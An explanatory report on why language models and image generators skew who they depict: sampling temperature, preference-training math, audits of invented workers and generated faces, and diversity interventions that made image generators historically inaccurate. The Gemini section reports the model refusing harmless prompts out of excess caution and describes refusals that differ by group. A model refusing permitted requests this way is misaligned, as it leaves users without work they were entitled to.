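A language model's sampler has a setting called temperature. Before drawing a token, the program raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At t = 1 nothing changes. Take a model that continues "The doctor picked up" with "his bag" 60% of the time and "her bag" 40%. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities, giving 0.36 and 0.16, so "his" rises to 69%. At 0.2 it reaches 88%, and close to zero the program picks "his" every time. A temperature of 2 lowers "his" to 55%.

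Lowering the temperature always makes the more probable option even more probable. Guidance, however, compares two estimates, so it can move a picture away from the majority, as it did for the occupation with 55% women.

Raising the temperature can restore variety, but it also makes incoherent text more likely. Temperature acts on one token at a time, and at any given point the vocabulary contains thousands of tokens that make no sense. A high temperature makes all of them more likely, and one bad token can make everything after it incoherent. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, asked a tuned model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. At a temperature of 1.4 the stories varied more, but one of the published examples breaks down into fragments of code.

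Token-by-token temperature can also change which complete text is the most probable. Suppose "his" has a probability of 0.6 and leads to two equally likely endings, while "her" has a probability of 0.4 and leads to only one. The most probable complete sentence starts with "her", with a probability of 0.4 compared with 0.3 for each of the other two. But a program at a temperature near zero would pick "his" first, so it would never produce that sentence.

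### From 80% of raters to 99.9999% of answers

Preference training usually starts with people comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then tunes the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model but has the same ideal solution.

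Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns this share into a difference in reward:

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

Training then looks for the set of answer probabilities, π, that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref holds the answer probabilities of the model before this stage. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the tuned model's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart, so β fixes the price of changing the model.

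At the best solution, moving a little probability from B to A can't improve the total. This requires r − β·log(π/π_ref) to have the same value for both answers. Rearranging gives

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

and substituting the reward difference gives

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues state this result as π ∝ π_ref·p^(1/β). They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the odds among raters to a power between 10 and 100. The table assumes both answers were equally likely before tuning.

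| Raters who prefer A | A's share, β = 1 | A's share, β = 0.1 | A's share, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | effectively 100% |

The starting probabilities matter most when raters are nearly divided. If the earlier model gave A a 20% chance, then at β = 0.1 an 80% preference for A would raise that chance above 99.99%, but a 55% preference would raise it only to 65%. If raters had no preference, the tuned model would have the same skew as the earlier model.

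The derivation makes strong assumptions. Everyone's choices must come from one shared reward, and the reward model must learn that reward exactly. The language model must also be flexible enough to reach the best solution, and training must continue until it does, though in practice developers often stop earlier. Pairs of real answers also usually differ in many ways, so a preference about a character's gender may be hard to separate from one about style.

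A better reward model would not solve the problem, because the derivation already assumes a perfect one. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that if a 51% majority preferred one answer, a model trained to maximise reward with no KL term would give that answer every time. They call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse", and argue that early stopping can't fully prevent it because the training target is itself skewed.

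Some of this concentration is useful. If 80% of raters prefer the correct answer and the rest are mistaken, a model that gives the wrong answer 20% of the time is worse than one that never does. But the formula doesn't distinguish mistakes from differences in taste, or from cases where varied outputs are wanted.

In the doctor stories, Slocum and colleagues found that the DPO-tuned model kept returning to the same name, gender and family relationship. Both stories they print from it at normal temperature are about a Dr. Amelia who is caring for her father. The enlarged majority is whichever answer the raters or the earlier model favoured, which may not match the majority in the workforce.

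Their remedy splits the KL term into two parts that developers can set separately, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the model close to its predecessor. With the right settings, an 80% preference for A would lead the model to produce A 80% of the time, again assuming equal starting probabilities. Settings between these and standard training gave the best results. On hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, the more varied model solved 10% more than standard DPO, but standard DPO did better on easy and medium problems.

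### Raters' tastes in pictures

Developers also use reward models to select training images and to tune image generators, and these models can have unintended preferences. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) tested five widely used reward models on sets of images that differed mainly in race or gender presentation. Each model consistently scored some groups higher than others. When the researchers optimised images to score higher on two of the models, HPS and ImageReward, subjects of various races shifted towards looking White.

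*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that several reward models trained on human choices also favour attractive faces. ImageReward was less affected, possibly because the instructions to its raters put the least emphasis on personal or aesthetic taste.

### Typicality bias

A majority can grow even if raters have no opinion about the group in question. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias when it affects preference ratings. They write the reward for an answer as its real quality plus a bonus for being typical:

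reward = quality + α·log π_ref + noise

A positive α means that, of two equally good answers, raters favour the one a base model would be more likely to write.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The answer that was more probable under a base model tended to be rated more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality. If familiar wording is clearer, part of the higher rating would be justified.

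Putting this reward into the earlier solution gives

π ∝ π_ref^(1 + α/β) · e^(quality/β)

Among equally good answers, only the first factor matters, and it has the same effect as a low temperature applied to whole answers. If α equalled β, the exponent would be 2, and a model that made 80% of its engineers men before tuning would make 94% of them men afterwards. The measured 0.57 cannot be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from probabilities averaged per token, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer.

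Typicality bias enlarges whatever majority the base model's outputs already have, so it could help explain why a tuned model writes even more male engineers than its base model. It can't explain a reversal, such as a tuned model writing mostly female doctors when its base model wrote mostly male ones.

Preference training can't account for all of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems written by Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, differed from each other at successive stages of training. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after preference training with DPO. More than two-thirds of the loss came before preference training began.

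Models can lose variety at different stages of post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of a model, Think and Instruct, through the same three kinds of post-training. Think lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, and Instruct during DPO. On three mathematics and coding tasks, DPO made Think's answers slightly more varied.

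Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for several answers with their probabilities, instead of a single answer. When asked directly to name a US state, models kept returning a few answers such as California and Texas. With the new prompt, the distribution of answers was much closer to how often each state appears in a large web corpus. In creative writing, the method increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. However, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse. Even when it works, it moves the output back towards the base model, so it would also bring back any skew the base model had.

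### When fine-tuning leaves too much variety

Supervised fine-tuning does not have to narrow a model's output. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If responses split 80:20 between two answers, this probability is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and if they split evenly, it is 0.5. Dividing the model's probability by that of the people it should imitate gives a ratio that is above 1 when the model is too uniform and below 1 when it is too varied.

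They show mathematically that training on a limited sample can push the ratio either way. Random differences between training runs raise it. The model's systematic error can raise or lower it, depending on whether the model gives too much or too little probability to answers common among people. A model that initially spreads its probability widely may still be too varied after a little training.

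Excess variety was rarer in the experiments than the theory allows. It appeared in small models trained from scratch on an artificial language, but only with the smallest samples. Before fine-tuning, two Qwen models also wrote programs that were more varied than human solutions, and fine-tuning brought them closer to the human level. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the four models began too uniform, with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. The fourth started closest to the human level and at first became more uniform with training. After roughly 3,000 example answers, the typical ratio was within 10% of the human level for every model on every survey.

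The narrowing that often follows supervised fine-tuning may reflect too few examples or overly uniform ones, which more data from the right population can fix. But in preference training, even the ideal solution is more concentrated than the raters' opinions, and Skobelev and colleagues note that this effect persists however much preference data a developer collects.

A ratio of 1 also does not show which group is in the majority. A model that made 80% of its nurses men would score the same 0.68 as one that made 80% of them women.

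## Who appears when a request leaves the person open

If a user asks a language model to invent an electrician, or an image generator to draw "a person", the model has to choose the person's gender, age and ethnicity. Recent audits find that these choices are almost always skewed, but in different directions. Four language models underrepresented White workers relative to the US workforce, while two leading image generators drew almost only White people. Most models of both kinds produced too few Black people. The default gender depended on the model, and sometimes on a single word in the prompt.

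### Invented workers

Van der Linden and colleagues asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to "generate a profile" for a worker in each of 41 US occupations. Every profile had seven fields, including name, gender, ethnicity and salary. The team collected up to 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model, over 1.5 million in total. They sent each request in a new conversation so that a model couldn't balance a profile against earlier ones.

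Most of the models hardly varied gender within an occupation. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, while GPT-4 did so for 99% of workers and Gemini for 89%. The dominant gender usually matched the real majority, but in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation it did not. In 20 of those 27, the models made a mostly male occupation mostly female. Women are 23% of American chefs, for example, but were between 59% and 100% of the chefs in the profiles, depending on the model.

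Averaged over occupations and models, White workers were 31 percentage points below their share of the workforce and Black workers 9 points below. Hispanic workers were 17 points above theirs and Asian workers 12 points above. The nine-point gap is large for Black workers because they make up only about 11% of the typical occupation. They almost disappeared from many jobs and appeared mainly in a few stereotyped ones, such as security guards and bus drivers in GPT-4's outputs.

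The White shortfall is partly due to how workers are counted. The workforce statistics count someone who is both Hispanic and White in both groups, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The models gave fewer than 1% of their workers more than one label. If every worker had exactly one label in both sets of figures, the four gaps would roughly cancel out, but they add up to −11. A model that matched the workforce perfectly but labelled these people only "Hispanic" would still seem to write too few White workers. This could account for about a third of the 31-point shortfall.

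Some occupations were far more distorted than the averages. All four models overstated the Hispanic share of housekeepers by about 48 percentage points, and 99.9% of Gemini's housekeepers were Hispanic. Mistral overstated the Asian share of biologists by 87 points, and DeepSeek overstated the Asian share of librarians by 82 points.

A model's profiles can be about as racially varied as the real workforce and still misrepresent it. Van der Linden and colleagues also measured entropy, which is higher when profiles are spread more evenly across groups. Gemini's racial entropy averaged 1.26, close to the workforce's 1.32, while the other three models scored between 0.62 and 0.83. Yet Gemini was further than any of them from the real share of White workers.

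The invented salaries were also more uniform than real ones. Across the occupations with usable data, American men earn a median of $7,592 a year more than women in the same job. In three of the four models, the median gap was zero.

### The regression, worked for one occupation

The curve that van der Linden and colleagues use to separate shift from exaggeration has this formula, fitted separately for each group:

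log(s / (1 − s)) = α + β × (x − m)

Here s is the group's share of a model's profiles for an occupation, x is the group's share of the real workforce in that occupation, and m is the group's median workforce share across the occupations. At the median occupation the last term is zero, so the intercept α alone determines the model's share, and the shift is that share minus m. The slope β sets the curve's steepness, which measures exaggeration.

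For women, m is about 36%. GPT-4 has α = −0.13 and β = 14.91, and Gemini has α = −0.93 and β = 6.81. The formula gives the following results for three workforce shares.

| Women in the workforce | GPT-4's curve | Gemini's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4% | 9% |
| 36% | 47% | 28% |
| 60% | 97% | 67% |

The middle row shows the shift of 11 points towards women for GPT-4 and 8 points towards men for Gemini. The outer rows show the exaggeration. On GPT-4's curve, an occupation with a 60% female workforce is almost entirely female in the outputs, while Gemini's curve stays much closer to the workforce.

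In the workforce data, 15% of engineers are women. For Gemini, the right-hand side of the formula is −0.93 + 6.81 × (0.15 − 0.36) = −2.36, which corresponds to about 9% women. But 78% of the engineers Gemini wrote were women.

The curve misses by so much because the team used a robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations far from the general pattern. Gemini's engineers and software developers are both extreme cases. Its software developers were 85% women, compared with 20% in the workforce. The team also published an ordinary regression on the same data, with an intercept of −0.52, which would put Gemini's shift at about one point towards women instead of eight towards men. The negative shift therefore describes Gemini's more typical occupations, but provides little information about the technical jobs where Gemini reversed the workforce majority.

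The table below gives the shifts for race in percentage points. Each group has its own median occupation, so the columns need not add up to zero.

| Group | GPT-4 | Gemini | Mistral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −23.7 | −44.3 | −34.6 | −17.7 |
| Black | −10.9 | −10.8 | −11.1 | −10.6 |
| Hispanic | +4.7 | +6.8 | +12.5 | −0.5 |
| Asian | −2.8 | +12.6 | −4.1 | −3.7 |

In the median occupation, all four models wrote too few White and Black workers, and three also wrote slightly too few Asian workers. Yet Asian workers were 12 points too common on average, so most of that surplus must come from a limited set of occupations, such as biologist and librarian, where the models far exceeded the real share.

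Van der Linden and colleagues see the similarities between the four models as a sign of shared causes, most plausibly overlapping training data. But they used only one prompt, so they can't rule out that the models reacted similarly to its wording.

### "A person" in pictures

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested two commercial image generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each generator produced 400 images per prompt, 3,200 in all. An automatic classifier labelled 95.9% of the people in Google's images as White, and 96.9% of those in OpenAI's.

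The two generators had opposite gender defaults. Of the people in Google's pictures, 93.7% were women, compared with 29.4% in OpenAI's. Pooling the pictures gives 61.5% women, a mild skew that describes neither generator. OpenAI's result also depended heavily on wording. "A human being" produced 0.8% women and "someone" produced 72.5%, though most users would consider the two prompts interchangeable.

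These prompts have no obvious reference distribution. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) instead asked for people with a certain occupation, from a certain American place or with a certain surname, which let them compare the pictures with US census data for each. They tested three fast, inexpensive generators with 150 prompts and 100 pictures per prompt: Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Flux Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo.

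They measured the mismatch by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the generated and census shares. A distance of 0.31 means that at least 31% of the pictures would need a different racial label to match the census. Flux and Imagen averaged 0.31 and Stable Diffusion 0.45. Every generator came much closer to the census for surnames strongly linked to one national origin, such as Chen or Schmidt, with distances below 0.1.

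All three generators drew too few Black people. Imagen fell short of the census figure for every prompt where that figure was above 5%, and only 172 of its 15,000 pictures showed someone the classifier labelled Black. Imagen and Flux drew too many White people, while Stable Diffusion drew too few. Stable Diffusion drew too many Asian people as chief executives and actors but too few as nail technicians, so its errors did not simply follow stereotypes.

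*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) found a still wider range when it compared eight openly available generators, four Western and four Chinese, with the world's population. When the prompt asked only for a portrait of a person, the share of women ranged from 3% for one Western model to 95% for another. Three models drew White people more than 80% of the time, although White people make up about 11% of the world's population, and the Chinese model Hunyuan drew Asian people about 90% of the time. The averages for the Western and Chinese groups differed much less than the individual models within each group did.

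Age was more consistent. In six of the eight models, more than 80% of the people appeared to be between 20 and 39. For the two commercial generators, the average apparent age was 26.5 (Google) and 31.7 (OpenAI).

Counting gender and race separately can miss a group that is rare only when the two are combined. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures, 97.4% of people were under 40, 17.2% were women and 13.9% were Black. If these traits were independent, young Black women would make up 0.974 × 0.172 × 0.139 = 2.3% of the pictures. The actual share was 0.6%. Across the eight models, young Black women averaged 1.3%, compared with an estimated 5.3% of the world's population, and four of the models produced none.

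When the prompt included a negative emotion such as sadness or fear, the people in the images were also more often White, male and middle-aged. Kolors, a Chinese model, drew 46.2% women from the English prompt but 0.3% from a gender-neutral Chinese one. The three other Chinese models showed no such effect of language.

How often Black people appear varies by generator. For *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) asked Stable Diffusion XL for 10,000 photos of "a person". Of the people shown, 47% were White, 33% were Black and only 3% were Asian. The racial mix varied with the job title or description in the prompt. White people were the largest group for 21 of 25 occupations, but most cleaners and security guards were Black. "Terrorist" produced no White people and most often produced Middle Eastern people.

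### Similar faces and attractive faces

A generator can draw a group often enough and still make its members look alike. AlDahoul and colleagues noticed that Stable Diffusion XL's Middle Eastern men were nearly all bearded and brown-skinned, and that its Middle Eastern women all seemed to wear traditional clothing. To measure how alike the faces were, they used a neural network to convert each face into a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity between lists, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Across 1,000 generated faces per racial group, Middle Eastern faces were the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.61, and White faces the least. Further training on varied photographs from Flickr reduced the Middle Eastern figure to 0.41.

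Mucher and colleagues used a different network and found that Black faces were the most alike in all three generators they tested. They compared the similarity within each group with the similarity between groups, so general sameness in a generator's style does not explain the result. But the measuring network might be worse at telling Black people apart, which would raise their similarity scores even if the pictures were equally varied. Scoring real photographs of each group with the same network would help show whether the result comes from the generators or the network.

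Generated people are also better-looking than photographed ones. For *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) collected 51,300 faces from 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026. Most of the prompts combined a racial, ethnic or national term, a sex and an occupation, and none mentioned looks. A panel of 550 American adults rated the attractiveness of a sample of generated faces and real photographs from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with enough rated faces averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher.

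*Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* also reports that people rated AI-generated faces as more attractive, though it cites an earlier study that found the opposite for computer-generated faces. More realistic pictures may explain the change.

The extra attractiveness differed by race. Alvero and colleagues used three automated measures to compare faces from prompts that said "White" with faces from prompts that said "Black". These measures can favour White faces, so the team also ran them on real photographs. The gaps below are in standard deviations.

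| Automated measure | White–Black gap in photographs | White–Black gap in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| CelebA/SwinFace | 0.03 | 0.17 |

All three gaps were larger in the generated faces. If the measures were biased toward White faces by a constant amount, both columns would be affected equally, so such a bias can't explain the difference. The measures could still respond more strongly to polish or styling on a White face than on a Black one.

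### Why text and pictures disagree

The contrast between text and pictures is sharpest in Google's products. For an occupation where 79% of real workers are White, the fitted curve puts the White share of people in Gemini 2.5's text at about 34%. When asked for a person, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew a White person 95.9% of the time.

The profiles were for American workers in named occupations, while the picture prompts specified neither a job nor a country. Companies may also tune their text and image products differently. The format of the answer could matter as much as either difference. The profile form had a field for ethnicity, so the language model had to fill it in. American writers mostly mention race when someone isn't White, so the training text that names people's race describes relatively few White people. Photographs show people's skin whether or not anyone mentions it, so an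 image generator learns from the White majority directly.

None of these audits tested that explanation. One way to test it would be to ask the language models for short biographies without an ethnicity field and estimate ethnicity from the names they generate.

The two kinds of audit also label ethnicity differently. Text audits use the label a language model generates for its own character, while image audits use a classifier that infers ethnicity from a face. The classifier could label a man White when a language model would have labeled him Hispanic.

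### What classifiers get wrong

Mucher and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label race, and two members of the team labelled 300 of the same pictures. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.79 between the two people and averaged 0.72 between each person and Gemini. It fell to 0.46 for the Hispanic category, where most disagreements were between Hispanic and White, and Gemini applied the Hispanic label more readily than the people did. A measured surplus of Hispanic people or shortage of White people could therefore come partly from the classifier.

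More accurate software might not help, because some of the categories are hard to tell apart by sight. In a small test by Wei and colleagues, 19 people correctly identified White, Black and Asian faces 89% to 97% of the time, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with each other. The team merged those three groups into "Others", which made the labels more reliable, but an audit that uses the merged labels can't detect a generator that leaves out one of the three.

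The label "White" can also hide variation in skin tone. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, the two commercial generators had almost the same share of White people, but Google's pictures had darker and more varied skin tones on average. This comparison is uncertain because Google's generator drew mostly women, often with blush or other warm make-up, which changes the measured colour of the skin.

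Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, argue that software should not have the authority to decide anyone's gender, but that its guesses can still help measure average differences between people others perceive as men and as women. On this view, researchers can use a classifier to show that a generator draws few women engineers. They can't use it to measure how a generator treats transgender or nonbinary people, because it sorts everyone into two groups by appearance.

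Automated attractiveness scores can even show the wrong trend. Across three successive versions of the image generator Midjourney, the average gap between generated faces and photographs shrank from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations in automated scores but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points in human ratings. Alvero and colleagues suggest that measures trained on real photographs may miss what makes the newer faces appealing, so the researchers rely on human ratings to judge how attractive people find a generator's output.

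### Effects on viewers

AlDahoul and colleagues ran four survey experiments to test whether generated faces change what people believe. American participants saw six pictures, answered questions about details such as each person's apparent race and gender, and then estimated a real-world percentage. Some saw uniform pictures from the standard Stable Diffusion XL, and others saw varied pictures from the team's modified versions.

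| Question | Uniform pictures | Varied pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US chefs, dietitians or journalists who are White | All White | One person from each of six racial groups |
| Share of US accountants, math scientists or tailors who are men | All men | Half men, half women |
| Share of Middle Eastern men with beards | All bearded | Varying facial hair |
| Share of Middle Eastern women who wear head coverings | All covered | Half covered |

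For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures. People who saw the varied pictures gave lower estimates than those who saw none on all four questions. The uniform pictures raised estimates on three questions and had no significant effect on the one about White workers.

It made no significant difference whether participants believed the pictures came from an AI or an artist. The team chose a sample size to detect a medium effect, about half a standard deviation, so the label could still have had a smaller effect.

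A lower estimate is not necessarily more accurate, though AlDahoul and colleagues treat it as less biased. Only one in six people in the varied pictures was White, which is not the real share among American chefs either. The procedure probably also strengthened the effect, because participants made their estimates just after recording the race, gender or beard in each picture, and most people pay far less attention to a stock image.

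Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured people's choices instead of their estimates. Their 100 participants repeatedly looked at photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. At first they chose the White man 32% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. After seeing images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men, they chose the White man significantly more often. Abstract patterns, shown as a control, had no such effect.

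In both studies, people's judgements moved towards what the pictures showed. Alvero and colleagues found the opposite effect, with attractive generated faces making real people look worse by comparison. In their experiment, 570 American adults evaluated applicants for a customer service job. Everyone first rated the same four candidates, as a baseline for how strictly each person judged. Each participant then rated eight more profiles, illustrated with ordinary photographs, retouched versions of the same photographs, or AI-generated faces. These were mixed in with twelve profiles that had real photographs and were the same for everyone.

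The people who had seen AI-generated faces rated those twelve candidates 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness, both on seven-point scales. They would have advanced 72.5% of the candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% in the group that saw ordinary photographs. The differences were statistically significant, though only narrowly for hireability and interviews. Retouched photographs had no measurable effect.

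The experiment can't show that attractiveness was the cause, because the AI-generated faces also looked more polished than the photographs and differed from them in racial mix. The retouching was mild, so the experiment didn't test the effect of real faces that were as attractive as the generated ones. The team had picked AI faces with very high ratings, averaging 5.75 out of 7, while faces from the highest-rated generator averaged about 5.2. Ordinary generated faces would probably have a weaker effect.

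## How added diversity made image generators historically wrong

The simplest way for a company to make the people in generated images more varied is to add a request for variety to the user's prompt. It can also train the model to produce more variety. Both count as diversity interventions. They can make pictures of doctors or firefighters more representative, but they have also produced pictures that contradict the historical record when users asked for scenes from the past.

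### From request to picture

Suppose a user types "a firefighter". Software checks the prompt before the image generator receives it. If the prompt describes a person but names no race or gender, the software adds words. It may add specific terms, making the prompt "a Black woman firefighter", or a general instruction such as "from diverse racial groups". The generator treats the longer prompt like any other. The user sees the picture but usually not the added words.

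Adding specific terms to prompts gives the company close control over the result. When a caption stated a gender, Stable Diffusion's pictures matched it 98% of the time. Software that adds "woman" to half of the prompts and "man" to the rest should therefore produce close to 50% women. A general instruction gives the company less control over the mix, and the generator may put too many groups into one picture or fail to follow the instruction.

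A company can instead tune the model, for example by training it further on more varied pictures. The variety then comes from the model's weights and the prompt stays as the user wrote it, so reading the final prompt would not reveal the change.

The reweighting that OpenAI used on DALL·E 2's training data undid the damage from its filters but left the original male majority in place. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced another correction in July 2022. This technique was applied to the finished product, "at the system level," when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter." OpenAI wanted the images to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without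 it.

OpenAI did not explain the technique. "System level" suggests something outside the trained model, such as words added to the prompt, but the announcement doesn't mention any. The twelvefold rise in the evaluation is also hard to interpret, because it could be from 2% to 24% or from 8% to 96%. The evaluation measured whether users noticed variety, which they could do even when a picture was wrong.

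### "A doctor" and "a US senator in 1850"

Neither of these prompts names a race or gender, so both meet OpenAI's stated condition. But a US senator "in 1850" has to be a White man, because every senator that year was one. The first Black senator, Hiram Revels, took his seat in 1870, and the first woman, Rebecca Felton, in 1922.

Suppose a rule makes half the people in generated images women whenever a prompt doesn't specify a gender. The table compares Stable Diffusion 1.5's portraits of doctors with US physicians, and assumes the generator would draw only male senators without the rule.

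| Prompt | Women in the reference | Women before the rule | Women after the rule | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A portrait photo of a doctor" | 39.2% | 8.8% | 50% | −30.4 points | +10.8 points |
| "A US senator in 1850" | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 points | +50 points |

The rule removes about two-thirds of the gap for doctors but creates a 50-point gap for senators. No single share of women would be accurate for both groups. A share of 39.2% would match the medical profession exactly, but it would also make 39.2% of the senators women. The senators would be accurate only at 0%, which would leave no women among the doctors. If the rule also chose evenly among four racial groups, only one senator in eight would be a White man.

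The error about senators is also much easier to notice, because one picture of a woman in the Senate of 1850 proves it, while the skew among doctors shows up only in a count of many pictures.

To depict historical scenes accurately, an image generator needs information about who was there, and checking the prompt for a date would not provide it. "A doctor in 1850" could be a woman, since Elizabeth Blackwell had received an American medical degree in 1849, but very few doctors then were women. Turning off added diversity for all historical prompts would not solve the problem either, because a generator that draws almost everyone as White by default would then fill a medieval West African court with White people.

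### Google's account of Gemini

In February 2024, Google switched off the Gemini app's feature for generating pictures of people, three weeks after launching it. Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president, explained why in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature, which used the Imagen 2 model, to avoid violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. It had also tuned the feature to show a range of people, because Gemini has users all over the world. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players may want more than one ethnicity, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that.

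Raghavan said the tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He also said the model had over time become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

The first failure is adding diversity to pictures of historical groups that did not have it, such as early senators. The best-known examples are the pictures of people of colour as Nazi soldiers. The second failure is over-refusal, which is harder to measure because a refusal leaves no picture to check. Suppose a generator refuses 60 of 100 requests for a White teacher and none of 100 requests for a Black teacher. All 140 pictures it produces may match the requests, so an audit of the pictures would find no errors. A tester also has to count the refusals for each group.

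Refusals and wrong pictures can also come from different parts of a product, so fixing one part may leave the other problem unsolved. OpenAI says that in DALL·E 3, ChatGPT's existing safeguards on sensitive topics can cause a refusal, in addition to any measures in the image model itself.

Many outside observers concluded that Gemini was secretly adding diversity terms to users' prompts. Raghavan's account neither confirms this nor rules it out. He mentions only "tuning", which could mean further training, a standing instruction, rewritten prompts or some combination. He distinguishes the Gemini app from Google's underlying models and says the company tuned the app's image feature. That fits a layer added on top of Imagen 2 slightly better than a retrained Imagen 2, but it's weak evidence. Sending the same prompts directly to Imagen 2 would have been a better test. If the model alone drew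 historically accurate people, the error would have come from whatever the app added.

### Measuring the factuality tax

Because of the pause, the first controlled test of the problem could not include Gemini. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) used DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 instead. They added the diversity instructions themselves, so they could compare pictures of the same event with and without those instructions.

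The DoFaiR benchmark has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each entry names a historical event, a group of participants and the races or genders present among them. Its creators had the language model GPT-4o list famous events from different periods and cultures. They searched Wikipedia for passages about who took part, then had GPT-4o use those passages to label the races or genders in each group. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

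The researchers asked each generator for the faces of representative participants, then added one of two phrases from earlier research to the prompt. One was "from diverse racial groups", and the other was a condition that anyone could be a participant "irrespective of their skin color or races". For the gender entries, both phrases referred to gender instead of race. A classifier sorted every face into one of seven racial groups and one of two genders.

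One score is the share of seven racial groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out. Suppose everyone at an event was White, and the picture shows White, Black and East Asian faces. The picture is right about the presence of White people and the absence of four other groups, so it scores 5/7, or 71%. It also shows two groups too many, a surplus of 2/7, or 29%. The first score is lenient toward a picture with only East Asian faces, which would also get 71% because it is wrong about just two groups, even though it shows nobody who could have been there.

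DALL·E 3 scored 64.9% on race without added words, and the two phrases lowered this to 56.6% and 56.4%. The surplus of racial groups rose from 19.0% to 28.4% and 31.0%, so the average picture had between 2.0 and 2.2 groups too many, up from about 1.3. Stable Diffusion's score fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% and 58.6%.

Adding a diversity phrase did not always make a picture less accurate. On the race entries, the phrases increased the number of racial groups in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all cases. Some events involved people of several races, so a more varied picture could be equally or more accurate.

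Wan and colleagues also report that the interventions increased the divergence from real diversity levels by 181.66% on average. This figure exaggerates the effect. It averages four increases for DALL·E 3, about 50% and 63% for race and 305% and 309% for gender, and the gender increases are so large mainly because the surplus started at only 5.2%. One of the gender increases also looks unreliable, because all four of its published scores are identical to Stable Diffusion's. The race results are a better guide. In those, the accuracy score fell by about eight points.

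Mistakes by the face classifier or in the answer key affect pictures made both with and without the added phrases, so they probably explain little of that loss, though they could explain part of the low starting score. Even so, DALL·E 3 seems to have depicted historical demographics poorly before anyone asked it for diversity. The baseline pictures may also reflect interventions, because a commercial generator can rewrite prompts on its own.

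### Looking up the facts first

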